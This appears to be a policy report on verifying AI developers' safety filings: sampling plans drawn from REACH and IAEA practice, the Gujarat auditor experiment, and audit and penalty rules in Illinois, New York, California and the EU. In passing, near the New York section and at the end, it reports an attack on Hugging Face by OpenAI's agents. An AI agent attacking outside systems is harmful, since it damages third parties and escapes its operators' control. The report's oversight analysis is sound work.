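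The values 1.645 and 1.282 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and 10% error rates. With about 480 questions, the auditor should flag the claim if the model scores below roughly 82.3%. Detecting a ten-point gap would take about 130 questions, and detecting a two-point gap would take about 2,860. If the developer's 85% is itself an estimate from a different sample of questions, both samples need about 990 questions each to detect the five-point gap.

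If each re-test wrongly fails an honest claim 5% of the time, an auditor who re-tests 20 honest claims has a 64% chance of failing at least one. A registry should therefore repeat a failed test with new questions before it accuses anyone. An honest claim would fail both tests only 0.25% of the time. However, requiring two failures also lets more inflated claims through, because a model with a true score of 80% would be caught in both tests only 81% of the time.

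### Random and risk-based selection

An auditor who picks suspicious dossiers should find more faults per check than one who picks at random. ECHA reports that concerns about the dossier prompted 86% of its checks on chemical dossiers in 2012, and that the other 14% were random.

ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH Progress Report 2013* (2014) gives cumulative figures since 2009, which imply that ECHA found deficiencies in 70% of the dossiers it picked at random (122 of 175) and in 65% of the others (766 of 1,173). But ECHA checked the random dossiers in full, whereas many of its other checks covered only one or a few types of data. A narrow check has fewer chances to find a fault, though it presumably takes less time. A fair comparison of the two ways of choosing dossiers would require checks of the same depth.

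The 175 random dossiers probably say little about low-tonnage chemicals, because ECHA was concentrating on the two highest tonnage bands at the time.

ECHA said random checks would also gradually show how well registrants comply and help it improve its criteria for identifying suspicious dossiers. If the software never flags a certain kind of bad dossier, only a check of dossiers it has passed will reveal the problem. Registrants also can't predict a random draw, whereas they can learn what makes a dossier look suspicious, tidy up those parts and neglect the rest.

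The draw has to be honest too. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a method for data that a company wants to keep private:

1. The company lists its items and registers a hash of each one with several independent servers, which fixes the list.
2. A few seconds later, a public network produces a random number that nobody could have predicted.
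3. A fixed formula turns that number into a selection of items, which the company must reveal.
4. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and an item that the company fails to produce counts as faulty.

A company could try to get round this by registering several versions of its list and showing only the one with the most favourable sample. With 1,000 items, of which 10 are bad, a 10% sample misses all the bad ones 35% of the time. If the company can draw five samples, at least one misses them all 88% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues therefore allow only one list under a name agreed in advance.

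A registry that receives the whole dossier can draw the sample of claims itself, but it should still fix the list of claims first and base the draw on a number that outsiders can verify. Random selection will always miss a test that the developer ran but left off the list.

### What a 20% target guarantees

For its first decade, REACH required ECHA to check at least 5% of dossiers. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) raised the minimum to 20% of the dossiers companies had submitted by the 2018 deadline. ECHA had until the end of 2023 to meet this minimum for chemicals registered at 100 tonnes a year or more, and has until the end of 2027 for the rest. According to Bergeson & Campbell, it had checked 34% of the higher-tonnage registrations by the end of 2024.

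The 20% came from an estimate of how many chemicals would need more data, not from a calculation of detection probability. In ECHA's *REACH Evaluation Joint Action Plan*, the agency and the Commission estimated that 35 to 40% of chemicals above 100 tonnes and 20% of those below would need more data. They expected this to mean checking about 20% of dossiers. The Commission also considered 20% realistic given ECHA's resources.

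The meaning of the percentage depends heavily on what ECHA counts as a check. ECHA's *What does 5% mean?* explains how the agency met the earlier target for registrations due in 2010. By the end of 2013, it had completed 321 "overall" checks, which cover everything in a dossier that matters for safe use, and 809 "targeted" ones. Some targeted checks covered only one type of data, according to ECHA's *What is Compliance Check?*, but they also counted towards the target.

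| Coverage of the 2010 registrations by the end of 2013 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Registrations with an overall check | 321 of 19,772 | 1.6% |
| Registrations with any check | 1,130 of 19,772 | 5.7% |
| Substances with any check | 957 of about 2,700 | 35% |

Joint filing later raised the figures further. Shortly before the target went up, ECHA had checked about 2,700 dossiers in total, according to CIRS. In 2019 alone, its 301 checks covered almost 3,000 dossiers, as Teknoscienze's *In 2019, ECHA increased the number of checks* reported. ECHA had started sending its decisions to every company that registered the chemical, instead of only the lead registrant. This change probably explains most of the jump, because the number of checks had risen by only about half.

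Coverage figures also become outdated as companies revise their dossiers. ECHA's total includes every dossier it has checked since 2009, even those rewritten after the check. The joint action plan forecast about 15,000 updates a year, while ECHA's 313 checks in 2024 covered fewer than 2,000 registrations.

ECHA mostly picks dossiers it suspects. If it instead drew its 20% at random, each bad dossier would have a one in five chance of being checked, and the results would give a precise estimate of how common bad dossiers were. Neither is guaranteed under its current approach. Checking suspect dossiers is still a sensible use of ECHA's time, because its main purpose is to get gaps filled.

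A fixed percentage is a poor basis for a sampling plan. If 5% of dossiers are false, a registry of 200 dossiers needs 51 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one. A registry of 66,000, about the size of REACH at the end of 2018, needs only 59. A 20% rule would require 40 checks in the small registry, which is too few, and 13,200 in the large one.

### How nuclear inspectors choose a sample

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) chooses a detection probability, then calculates how many checks it needs to reach it. Countries declare how much nuclear material they hold at each facility, and IAEA inspectors measure a sample of the containers to look for signs that someone has removed a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a bomb. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95%, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons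 for AI Treaties* (2023).

A cheat could take a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many. Inspectors therefore make quick, rough measurements of many containers to find large losses, and precise measurements of a random sample to find small ones. They calculate the probability of detecting each way of spreading the theft, and judge their plan by the lowest result.

*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) gives an invented but realistic example. A plant declares 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each holding 60 kg of the isotope uranium-235, and a significant quantity is 75 kg. Inspectors measure 44 cylinders: 25 with an instrument that has a typical error of 15%, 12 with one that has an error of 2%, and 7 with one that has an error of 0.1%.

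If the cheat takes the 75 kg from two cylinders, any of the instruments would almost certainly detect the loss, but the inspectors have only a 17% chance of picking at least one of them. If the cheat takes 150 grams from each of the 500, every cylinder the inspectors pick will be short, but only by 0.25%. Only the best instrument has a real chance of detecting that, but seven measurements with it would raise an alarm about 92% of the time, so the cheat would do better to empty a few cylinders.

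A cheat who also steals from the plant's depleted uranium is even less likely to be caught. Bevill and colleagues calculate that taking about 80% of a significant quantity from the enriched cylinders and 20% from the depleted ones cuts the detection probability to 11%. Inspectors who planned for each stock separately would overestimate their chance of detecting the theft.

A developer could tell one big lie about a dangerous ability, or make each of 40 safety scores look two points better than it is. An auditor can catch the big lie with a quick check of every claim, such as reading the logs and comparing the filed score with the raw results. Catching the small exaggerations takes careful re-tests, and pooling the results helps. *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, a study of IAEA methods, notes that a statistic combining the differences across many items detects small, widespread falsification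 better than item-by-item tests do.

For example, an auditor might re-test those 40 scores with 200 questions each. If the scores are around 85%, each re-test has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a two-point exaggeration in a single score could easily be chance. The average difference across all 40 has a standard error of only 0.4 points, which makes a two-point exaggeration obvious. Questions slightly harder than the developer's would also lower the scores, so the auditor should first try the new questions on another developer's model.

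Before using the IAEA's method, an AI registry would have to define its own "significant quantity", meaning the amount of falsehood that would change the conclusion about safety. In many dossiers, that amount could be a single false claim.

### Few frontier models: sampling claims

Few companies develop frontier models, so a registry can examine every model and sample claims from each dossier. For each claim, the auditor should ask whether the safety conclusion would still hold if the claim were false. In Anthropic's risk report, for example, an auditor should first check the evidence that the models' abilities are limited, since METR's agreement depended mainly on that.

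Suppose 20 of a dossier's 200 claims are critical in this sense, and the auditor can make 50 checks. The table compares two ways of using those checks, again assuming that checking a false claim always reveals that it is false.

| False claims in the dossier | 50 claims at random | All 20 critical claims and 30 others at random |
|---|---|---|
| One critical claim | 25% | 100% |
| Ten ordinary claims | 95% | 85% |

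The second plan is clearly better for safety because the auditor examines every critical claim, although it lowers the probability of detection on the ordinary claims by ten percentage points. If checks catch only 70% of the false claims they examine, the chance of exposing the false critical claim falls to 70% under the second plan and 18% under the first. The auditor can raise the 70% by using more than one method on each critical claim, which is probably a better use of money than checking more ordinary claims.

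The registry should decide which claims are critical, because a developer could label its weakest evidence as minor. The random checks give some protection if the registry misjudges a claim. They also show how carefully the developer prepared the rest of the dossier.

The auditor can do the random checks in stages. ISO (2022), the international standards body, has a two-stage plan for audits. If the first sample contains no faults, the auditor accepts the whole set, and if it contains many, the auditor rejects the set. If it contains only a few, the auditor draws a second sample and judges the two together. The plan allows smaller samples where the auditor has more trust in the organisation. An AI registry could similarly check fewer claims from developers with a good record, but only for ordinary claims. Otherwise a developer could earn trust on unimportant claims and use it to avoid scrutiny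 of important ones.

### Thousands of systems: sampling dossiers first

A registry of ordinary AI systems, such as software for hiring or lending, could have thousands of entries, so it has to sample dossiers first and then sample claims within them. It can combine random and risk-based selection by giving every dossier some chance of a check and suspicious ones a higher chance. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) describes how security inspectors can use what they know about people or items to set these probabilities.

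Imagine a registry with 5,000 systems and enough staff for 250 checks a year. It classes 200 systems as high-risk because they affect many people, have had complaints, or have developers who make unusually strong claims about them. It randomly selects 100 of these and 150 of the other 4,800 to check.

| Group | Systems | Checked | Deficient | Estimated deficient in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
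| High-risk | 200 | 100 | 60 | 120 |
| Other | 4,800 | 150 | 30 | 960 |
| Total | 5,000 | 250 | 90 | 1,080 |

In this invented example, a check of a high-risk system is three times as likely to find a deficiency as a check of any other system. The auditors found deficiencies in 36% of the dossiers they checked, but that overstates the rate for the whole registry because they checked a disproportionate number of high-risk systems. Weighting each risk group by its share of the registry gives an estimate of about 22%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

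The auditor then samples the claims in each chosen dossier. If a dossier has 40 claims, the auditor might check the five critical ones and ten chosen at random from the other 35. If four of those 35 are false, the ten checks have a 76% chance of including at least one of them.

Multiplying the two levels gives the chance that a false filing comes to light in a given year. For a high-risk system with four false ordinary claims, it is 50% × 76%, or 38%. For any other system, it is only about 2.4%. With odds that low, deterrence has to come mostly from penalties.

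Those odds are also why the registry should still run cheap automated checks on all 5,000 dossiers. Software can spot missing fields, scores that contradict each other and test results that appear in more than one company's filing. The registry can use these findings to decide which systems belong in the high-risk group the following year.

### When an update needs a new check

ECHA plans to screen its whole database again from time to time, because dossiers change. AI models change much faster, and an auditor can't start again after every update. Three kinds of event should trigger a new check:

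- The developer retrains the model, or changes the tools, instructions or safeguards that a checked claim depends on.
- The model's score on a fixed set of test questions moves by more than an agreed margin from the score of the last audited version.
- An incident contradicts a claim, or someone finds a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

Each update should be compared with the last audited version, not with the previous update. Otherwise a developer could make ten updates that each raise a dangerous ability by two points, and the total rise of 20 points would never trigger a check. A test of about 480 questions would detect a five-point change 90% of the time if the auditor had measured the earlier score precisely. If the test wrongly flags 5% of harmless updates, 20 such updates a year would produce about one false alarm, which is tolerable if it only leads to a closer look.

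A better way to draw out a model's abilities can overturn a claim even if the model hasn't changed, as GPT-5.6 Sol's tripled score on ARC-AGI-3 showed. After a discovery like that, the registry should recheck every low score that testers obtained with the old method, whichever company filed it.

The new check can be narrow. If a developer connects its model to laboratory software, the auditor should re-test the claims about biology and chemistry but can skip the claims about privacy. The auditor should also draw a new random sample of the ordinary claims, because a developer that knew the auditor would return to the same 30 could keep those accurate and neglect the others.

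Developers will probably describe most of their updates as too small to matter. The registry can test these claims by picking some of those updates at random and comparing each new version with the audited copy. If a developer reports 100 minor updates in a year and 10 of them are not minor, checking 20 gives the registry about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 10.

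## Who should check, and who should pay

A good sampling plan achieves little if the auditor wants to please the developer. A registry can have its own staff check the claims, let each developer hire an auditor, or assign auditors itself and pay them from a common pool. In most industries, including accounting, the company being audited hires the auditor. A field experiment in India compared this arrangement with assigned auditors and found that the same audit firms reported far more honestly when the company they audited did not choose or pay them.

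### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to get a yearly environmental audit, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired an audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could decertify a firm that filed false reports.

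Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. The sampling and laboratory work cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test an alternative at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly moved 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system made three changes together:

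- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- **Central payment.** A common pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the colleges would repeat.

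In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy, which they measured by comparing auditors' readings with the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of that year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants in the old system, whose auditors did not know anyone might check their work. The first two rows of the table cover dust and soot from boilers.

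| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the legal limit (75 to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for dust and soot, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that auditors made readings up, because an auditor who invents a reading wants one that passes without looking suspiciously good. An AI registry could check whether scores cluster in the same way just below developers' danger thresholds.

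In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Duflo and colleagues still found a difference when they compared reports by the same firm, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. These firms could measure pollution properly, but did so more often when the plant wasn't their paying customer.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. The dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. They had reason to worry about an accurate report because the board gave its harshest penalties to the worst polluters. In the year before the study, the board had cut off the electricity or water of roughly one plant in ten.

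The three original changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed or whether one would have worked alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that each depends on the others. A plant can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the readings. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even with back-checks. And an assigned auditor whose fee is below cost cannot afford to take the measurements. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. They did find signs that accuracy pay brought a further improvement, but they had no comparison group that stayed on flat pay in the second year.

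The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. It therefore doesn't show how companies react when a government charges them for auditors they did not choose.

### PIP and the certifier that never tested an implant

About 300,000 women received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). European law required an outside certifier, so PIP hired and paid the German company TÜV Rheinland, which reviewed the implant's design file and PIP's procedures for controlling production. The file listed an approved medical silicone, but PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial one.

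TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so staff had time to hide the industrial silicone. It never inspected PIP's business records or had an implant tested. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually many ruptures.

This case differs from Gujarat because the certifier could have missed the fraud even if it reported honestly. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine products or read business records, although they had to act on signs of a problem. A certifier assigned by lottery and paid from a common pool would also have missed the fraud if it had done only what the law required. The EU has since required certifiers of such devices to make a surprise visit at least once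 every five years and test samples of the product, but manufacturers still choose and pay the certifiers.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. Like most of California's SB 53, the audit rule applies only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

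The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a separate consulting contract would count.

Auditors may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Their report must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

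DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the Act gives state officials no explicit right to the unredacted report. The Act exempts unredacted reports from public records requests if officials have them, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some. But the developer is the first to decide what counts as a trade secret, even when it wants to hide an embarrassing finding.

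The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the Act, not whether the model is safe. Section 10 largely copies California's requirements for frontier frameworks and transparency reports. Under the Act's text, the audit covers only that section, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as covering the Act's obligations in general. The duty to report serious incidents, for example, is in Section 15, so the audit does not cover it.

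Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If a transparency report states that a model cannot help with a biological weapon, a determined auditor could cite this ban as a reason to test the model, which may be necessary to find out whether the statement is false. A less determined auditor could confirm that the report exists, compare it with the framework and declare substantial compliance. Either audit might satisfy the Act, and the developer chooses the auditor.

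The table compares Illinois's rules with the two systems in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Plant | Researchers, by lottery | Developer |
| Who pays | Plant | Common pool | Developer |
| Fee | Negotiated, often below cost | Set to cover the work | Negotiated, but cannot depend on the result |
| State certification of auditors | Yes | Yes | No |
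| Limit on repeat audits | Three years in a row | New allocation each year | None |
| Random back-checks | No | 20% of readings | No |

Illinois's system is much closer to Gujarat's old one, and it lacks two of the old system's safeguards. The ban on fees that depend on the result stops a company from paying only for a clean report. But a developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year, and other auditors will notice. AI auditors may depend on each client even more than Gujarat's did, because there are few frontier developers. An auditor with four equal clients loses a quarter of its income if one leaves.

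The best defence of Illinois's approach is that its audit reports are public. Gujarat's auditors sent their reports only to the plant and the board, but in Illinois researchers and journalists will be able to compare AI auditors' methods and notice superficial work. Concern for their reputation can also keep auditors honest. METR sharply criticised Anthropic's risk report even though Anthropic had given it access and could veto the review. But METR is a research group that depends on its credibility, and compulsory audits will also attract firms that compete on price. Readers of a public report can also spot a careless method more easily than a false result, because the evidence needed to detect the false result may be redacted.

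The audits might also never take place in this form. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, thinks the audit requirement may make Illinois's law more vulnerable to a federal challenge than California's or New York's. If the federal government creates its own audit requirement, developers may be able to follow that instead. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it includes independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

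### New York's proposed examiners, research centre and charge

New York considered compulsory audits before Illinois did. The original bill for its RAISE Act would have made large developers hire outside auditors, but an amendment removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

In late October 2026, two New York state legislators proposed a tougher version of the state's RAISE Act. State-licensed independent examiners would evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). The bill would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if they have no product on sale. Illinois's audit rule would not apply to such a company until its revenue passed $500 million.

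Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as company researchers to judge claims "without companies being able to run circles around them". He also said that outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had only a few days and limited access to company information.

Licensing would help the state exclude incompetent examiners and let it revoke the licences of dishonest ones. Gujarat could do both under its old system, but its auditors still misreported. The bill would do more for honesty if New York also chose the examiner and set the fee. A draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", would have the federal government license and oversee auditors, but developers would still hire them.

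New York's own officials would struggle to do the examinations. The state's AI oversight office announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, just over three months before enforcement of the RAISE Act was due to begin. He is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

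The state is building technical capacity elsewhere. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a public university. The centre will test frontier systems independently and train safety experts (Spangler, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*, 2026). Its work will include examining whether people can manipulate AI systems or get dangerous results from them (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026). Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State* reports that the centre will have more than 80 researchers, who will use the computers of the Empire AI consortium.

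Some of the money comes from a $30 million gift by donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, according to SUNY, the state university system. The centre does not depend on fees from developers, so it has less reason than a hired auditor to please them. But to examine unreleased models or internal logs, it still needs either the developer's consent or a law that requires access.

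The RAISE Act already requires large developers to pay a share of the oversight office's costs. Illinois has a similar charge to cover its own agency's costs. These charges threaten independence less than audit fees do, because a company cannot reduce its bill by finding a more lenient regulator. Neither charge pays for auditors now, but a legislature could extend either charge to create a common pool like the one that paid Gujarat's auditors.

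### How much access an auditor needs

A reader of an audit report needs to know how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for frontier AI.
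- **Level 2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor also looks at risks across the whole company, including models it uses only internally. This is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **Level 3** would leave fewer assumptions unchecked and cover the company's systems, procedures and risks more fully. It is not yet feasible.
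- **Level 4** would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

Auditors should get more access at higher levels of audit. Depending on the audit, this could include the model's internal workings, its training process, records of how the company used its computers, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. An auditor who can only send prompts to a model can re-test a capability claim but can't find out whether managers overruled the safety team.

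Until Level 4 becomes possible, even a good audit may miss a developer that lies systematically. A registry should therefore publish each audit's level beside its verdict. Illinois's access rule is broad enough to support a Level 2 audit, but an auditor could satisfy the Act with much less.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and a body that can discipline auditors, like the one the United States created for accountants in 2002. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and might gain business from its proposals. But the paper also calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay, and these could hurt auditors who are good at keeping clients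 happy.

### Secrets, security, staff and cost

Developers worry that auditors will learn trade secrets and later work for a rival. Companies already take this risk with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems. A developer can show the most sensitive records to a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. That seems enough for most evidence, although a small team will take longer and have fewer specialists.

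Security is a stronger reason for limits. Keeping a copy of a model's parameters at an auditor's office gives thieves another place to steal them from, so the auditor should usually test the model on the developer's computers. Illinois lets developers insist on this and also restrict note-taking and copying. Restricting notes and copies could ruin a back-check, because if the auditor keeps no record of which logs they read, nobody can later check whether they read them properly. The developer could instead store the auditor's working papers in a sealed archive on its premises, and the registry could hold a hash of them to reveal any later changes.

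The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and a long waiting period would exclude them when registries need them most. A narrower rule could bar former employees from auditing their old employer for two years but let them audit other developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations could combine their specialists for one audit. For example, a biosecurity laboratory might test the virology claims while a security company checked how the developer protects the model's parameters.

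Cost is the weakest objection for companies of this size. Suppose a thorough audit costs $3 million (a figure invented for illustration) and back-checks add 20%. The total of $3.6 million would be about 0.7% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois covers, and much less for the largest. The cost could matter more to a smaller developer, which is a reason to share it according to revenue.

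### Assigning auditors to a handful of developers

A registry with 20 filings a year has far fewer cases to handle than Gujarat's Pollution Control Board, which was responsible for about 20,000 plants. If the registry could hire enough experts like those at the UK's AI Security Institute, its own staff could check the critical claims in every dossier. Government staff have no client to lose, but politicians who want AI companies to invest may press them to be lenient, and a new government can cut their budget.

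The most promising arrangement for a state like New York combines assigned auditors with a small expert staff. The state would license auditors, exclude those with a conflict of interest, and randomly assign one of the rest to each developer. A charge on all developers would fund the auditors' fixed fees. The state's own experts, or a centre like the one at Binghamton, would repeat a random fifth of each auditor's tests. If an auditor had softened the results of ten tests, there would be about an 89% chance that at least one of those tests would be repeated.

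Paying auditors for accuracy would need more care than in Gujarat, where the auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants with the same methods. On an AI test, an auditor might get a higher score than the back-checker by being better at eliciting the model's abilities. A bonus for matching the back-check would then penalize good work and discourage thorough testing. The registry should base bonuses only on work that another expert can reproduce, such as scores under fixed settings and counts of refusals in the logs.

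## Penalties that make false filing unprofitable

Even a fully independent auditor won't deter false filings if a developer that gets caught still profits from them. The largest developers could pay the American fines for false AI safety statements with a few minutes' revenue. The EU's fines are far larger, but they will deter companies only if companies expect the authorities to impose them.

### When a false filing pays

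In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a decision about costs and benefits. By his reasoning, a penalty deters a false filing if

p × F > G

where p is the probability that the authorities detect the falsehood and punish it, F is the penalty, and G is what the developer gains by lying.

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can help amateurs with virology. An honest filing would delay the launch by three months while the company builds safeguards, costing it $30 million in profit. If the registry has a 40% chance of catching and punishing a lie, the penalty must exceed $75 million to make lying unprofitable. A $50 million fine would have an expected cost of $20 million, which is less than the $30 million the developer would lose by filing honestly.

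The probability p depends on whether the state sues and wins, as well as on detection. If an auditor has a 70% chance of finding the false claim, the state then has a 60% chance of suing, and it wins half its cases, then p is 21% and the fine must exceed $143 million. For ordinary systems in the invented registry of 5,000, where a false filing had a 2.4% chance of being discovered in a given year, the fine would have to be about 42 times the gain.

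Taking away the gain lowers the fine needed to make false filing unprofitable. If a developer that is caught must also hand over the $30 million it gained, the fine needs to exceed only $45 million at a 40% detection probability. A check before release can have the same effect, because a developer caught at that stage has not yet earned anything from the lie.

### Why a higher fine can't replace checking

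A registry that saves money by checking almost nothing may not be able to deter false filing with enormous fines, because a company can't pay more than it has. A $1 billion fine deters a start-up with $200 million no more than a $200 million fine does. The shareholders also pay the fine, while the manager who tones down a test result may have a bonus that depends on the launch date.

Auditors also make mistakes. If a re-test wrongly fails 5% of honest claims and each failure brings a $1 billion fine, an honest developer faces an expected fine of $50 million per re-tested claim and would be wise to make fewer claims. Wrongful fines also weaken deterrence, because lying then adds less to the risk of a fine. If the registry fines 40% of liars and 5% of honest developers, lying raises the risk by only 35 percentage points, and the fine in the virology example must exceed $86 million.

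Raising a fine can make it less likely to be paid. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and the EU's AI Act requires penalties to be proportionate. A judge may also want stronger proof before imposing a ruinous penalty, and a regulator may prefer to settle. If raising the fine from $100 million to $1 billion cut the chance of a developer paying it from 40% to 3%, the expected penalty would fall from $40 million to $30 million.

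Fines also do little about errors the developer doesn't know it has made. A company that believes a low score from a badly run test isn't lying when it reports that score, so the threat of a fine gives it little reason to file anything different. A re-test may be the only way to find out that the model is dangerous.

### The fines and what triggers them

New York has separate penalties for registration details and safety documents. A large developer that operates without a current registration, or leaves false details in it uncorrected, can be fined $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. The state's registration office imposes this fine. For the safety documents, only the attorney general can act, by suing for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) lists four triggers:

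- failing to publish or send a required document
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement
- failing to report a serious incident
- failing to follow the company's own frontier framework

California's SB 53 has the same four triggers and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. An earlier version set the cap at $10 million. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the reduction among several changes that legislators made to address opponents' concerns. Another change was an exception for false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer must meet both conditions, so an honest but careless statement can still break the law. New York has the same exception, according to New York State Senate's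 *Transparency requirements* (2026), and so does Illinois.

Illinois copied New York's penalty caps, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins. A summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft also lists a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to register.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets fines for companies that give national authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about AI systems in reply to a request. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models for intentionally or negligently breaching the Act, for giving the Commission wrong or incomplete information, or for refusing it access to a model.

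| Law | What the fine covers | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| New York, registration | Missing registration; false details left uncorrected | $1,000 a day |
| New York, safety rules | The four triggers above | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, registration | Missing registration | $1,000 a day |
| Illinois, safety rules | Violations of the Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
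| California, SB 53 | The same four triggers as New York | $1 million per violation |
| EU, Article 99(5) | Wrong, incomplete or misleading replies to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for small firms) |
| EU, Article 101 | Breaches by developers of general-purpose models, including wrong or incomplete replies | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

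New York's fines start in January 2027, and most of Illinois's safety rules a year later.

A developer with revenue of $500 million a year, which only just counts as large under the state laws, takes in $1 million in about 17 and a half hours. A developer with revenue of $50 billion needs about ten and a half minutes. The EU could fine the second company up to $1.5 billion. At a detection probability of 40%, that fine would deter a lie worth up to $600 million, whereas a single $1 million fine would deter only lies worth less than $400,000. The American caps would be too low even if every lie were detected, since a company that expects to gain $30 million from a lie would still profit after paying $1 million.

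A state could argue that one false claim repeated in several reports is several violations. Even 20 violations would cost at most $20 million in California and $58 million in New York, if the court there treated the last 19 as later violations. The daily fine for failing to register is smaller still, at $365,000 for a whole year.

State laws in California and New York ban all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but their penalty sections apply only to large developers. A start-up with a very powerful model and $100 million in revenue could break the ban without facing either law's fine.

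### Why California used older laws against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 under its unfair competition law, which covers deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law. Neither law is specific to AI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

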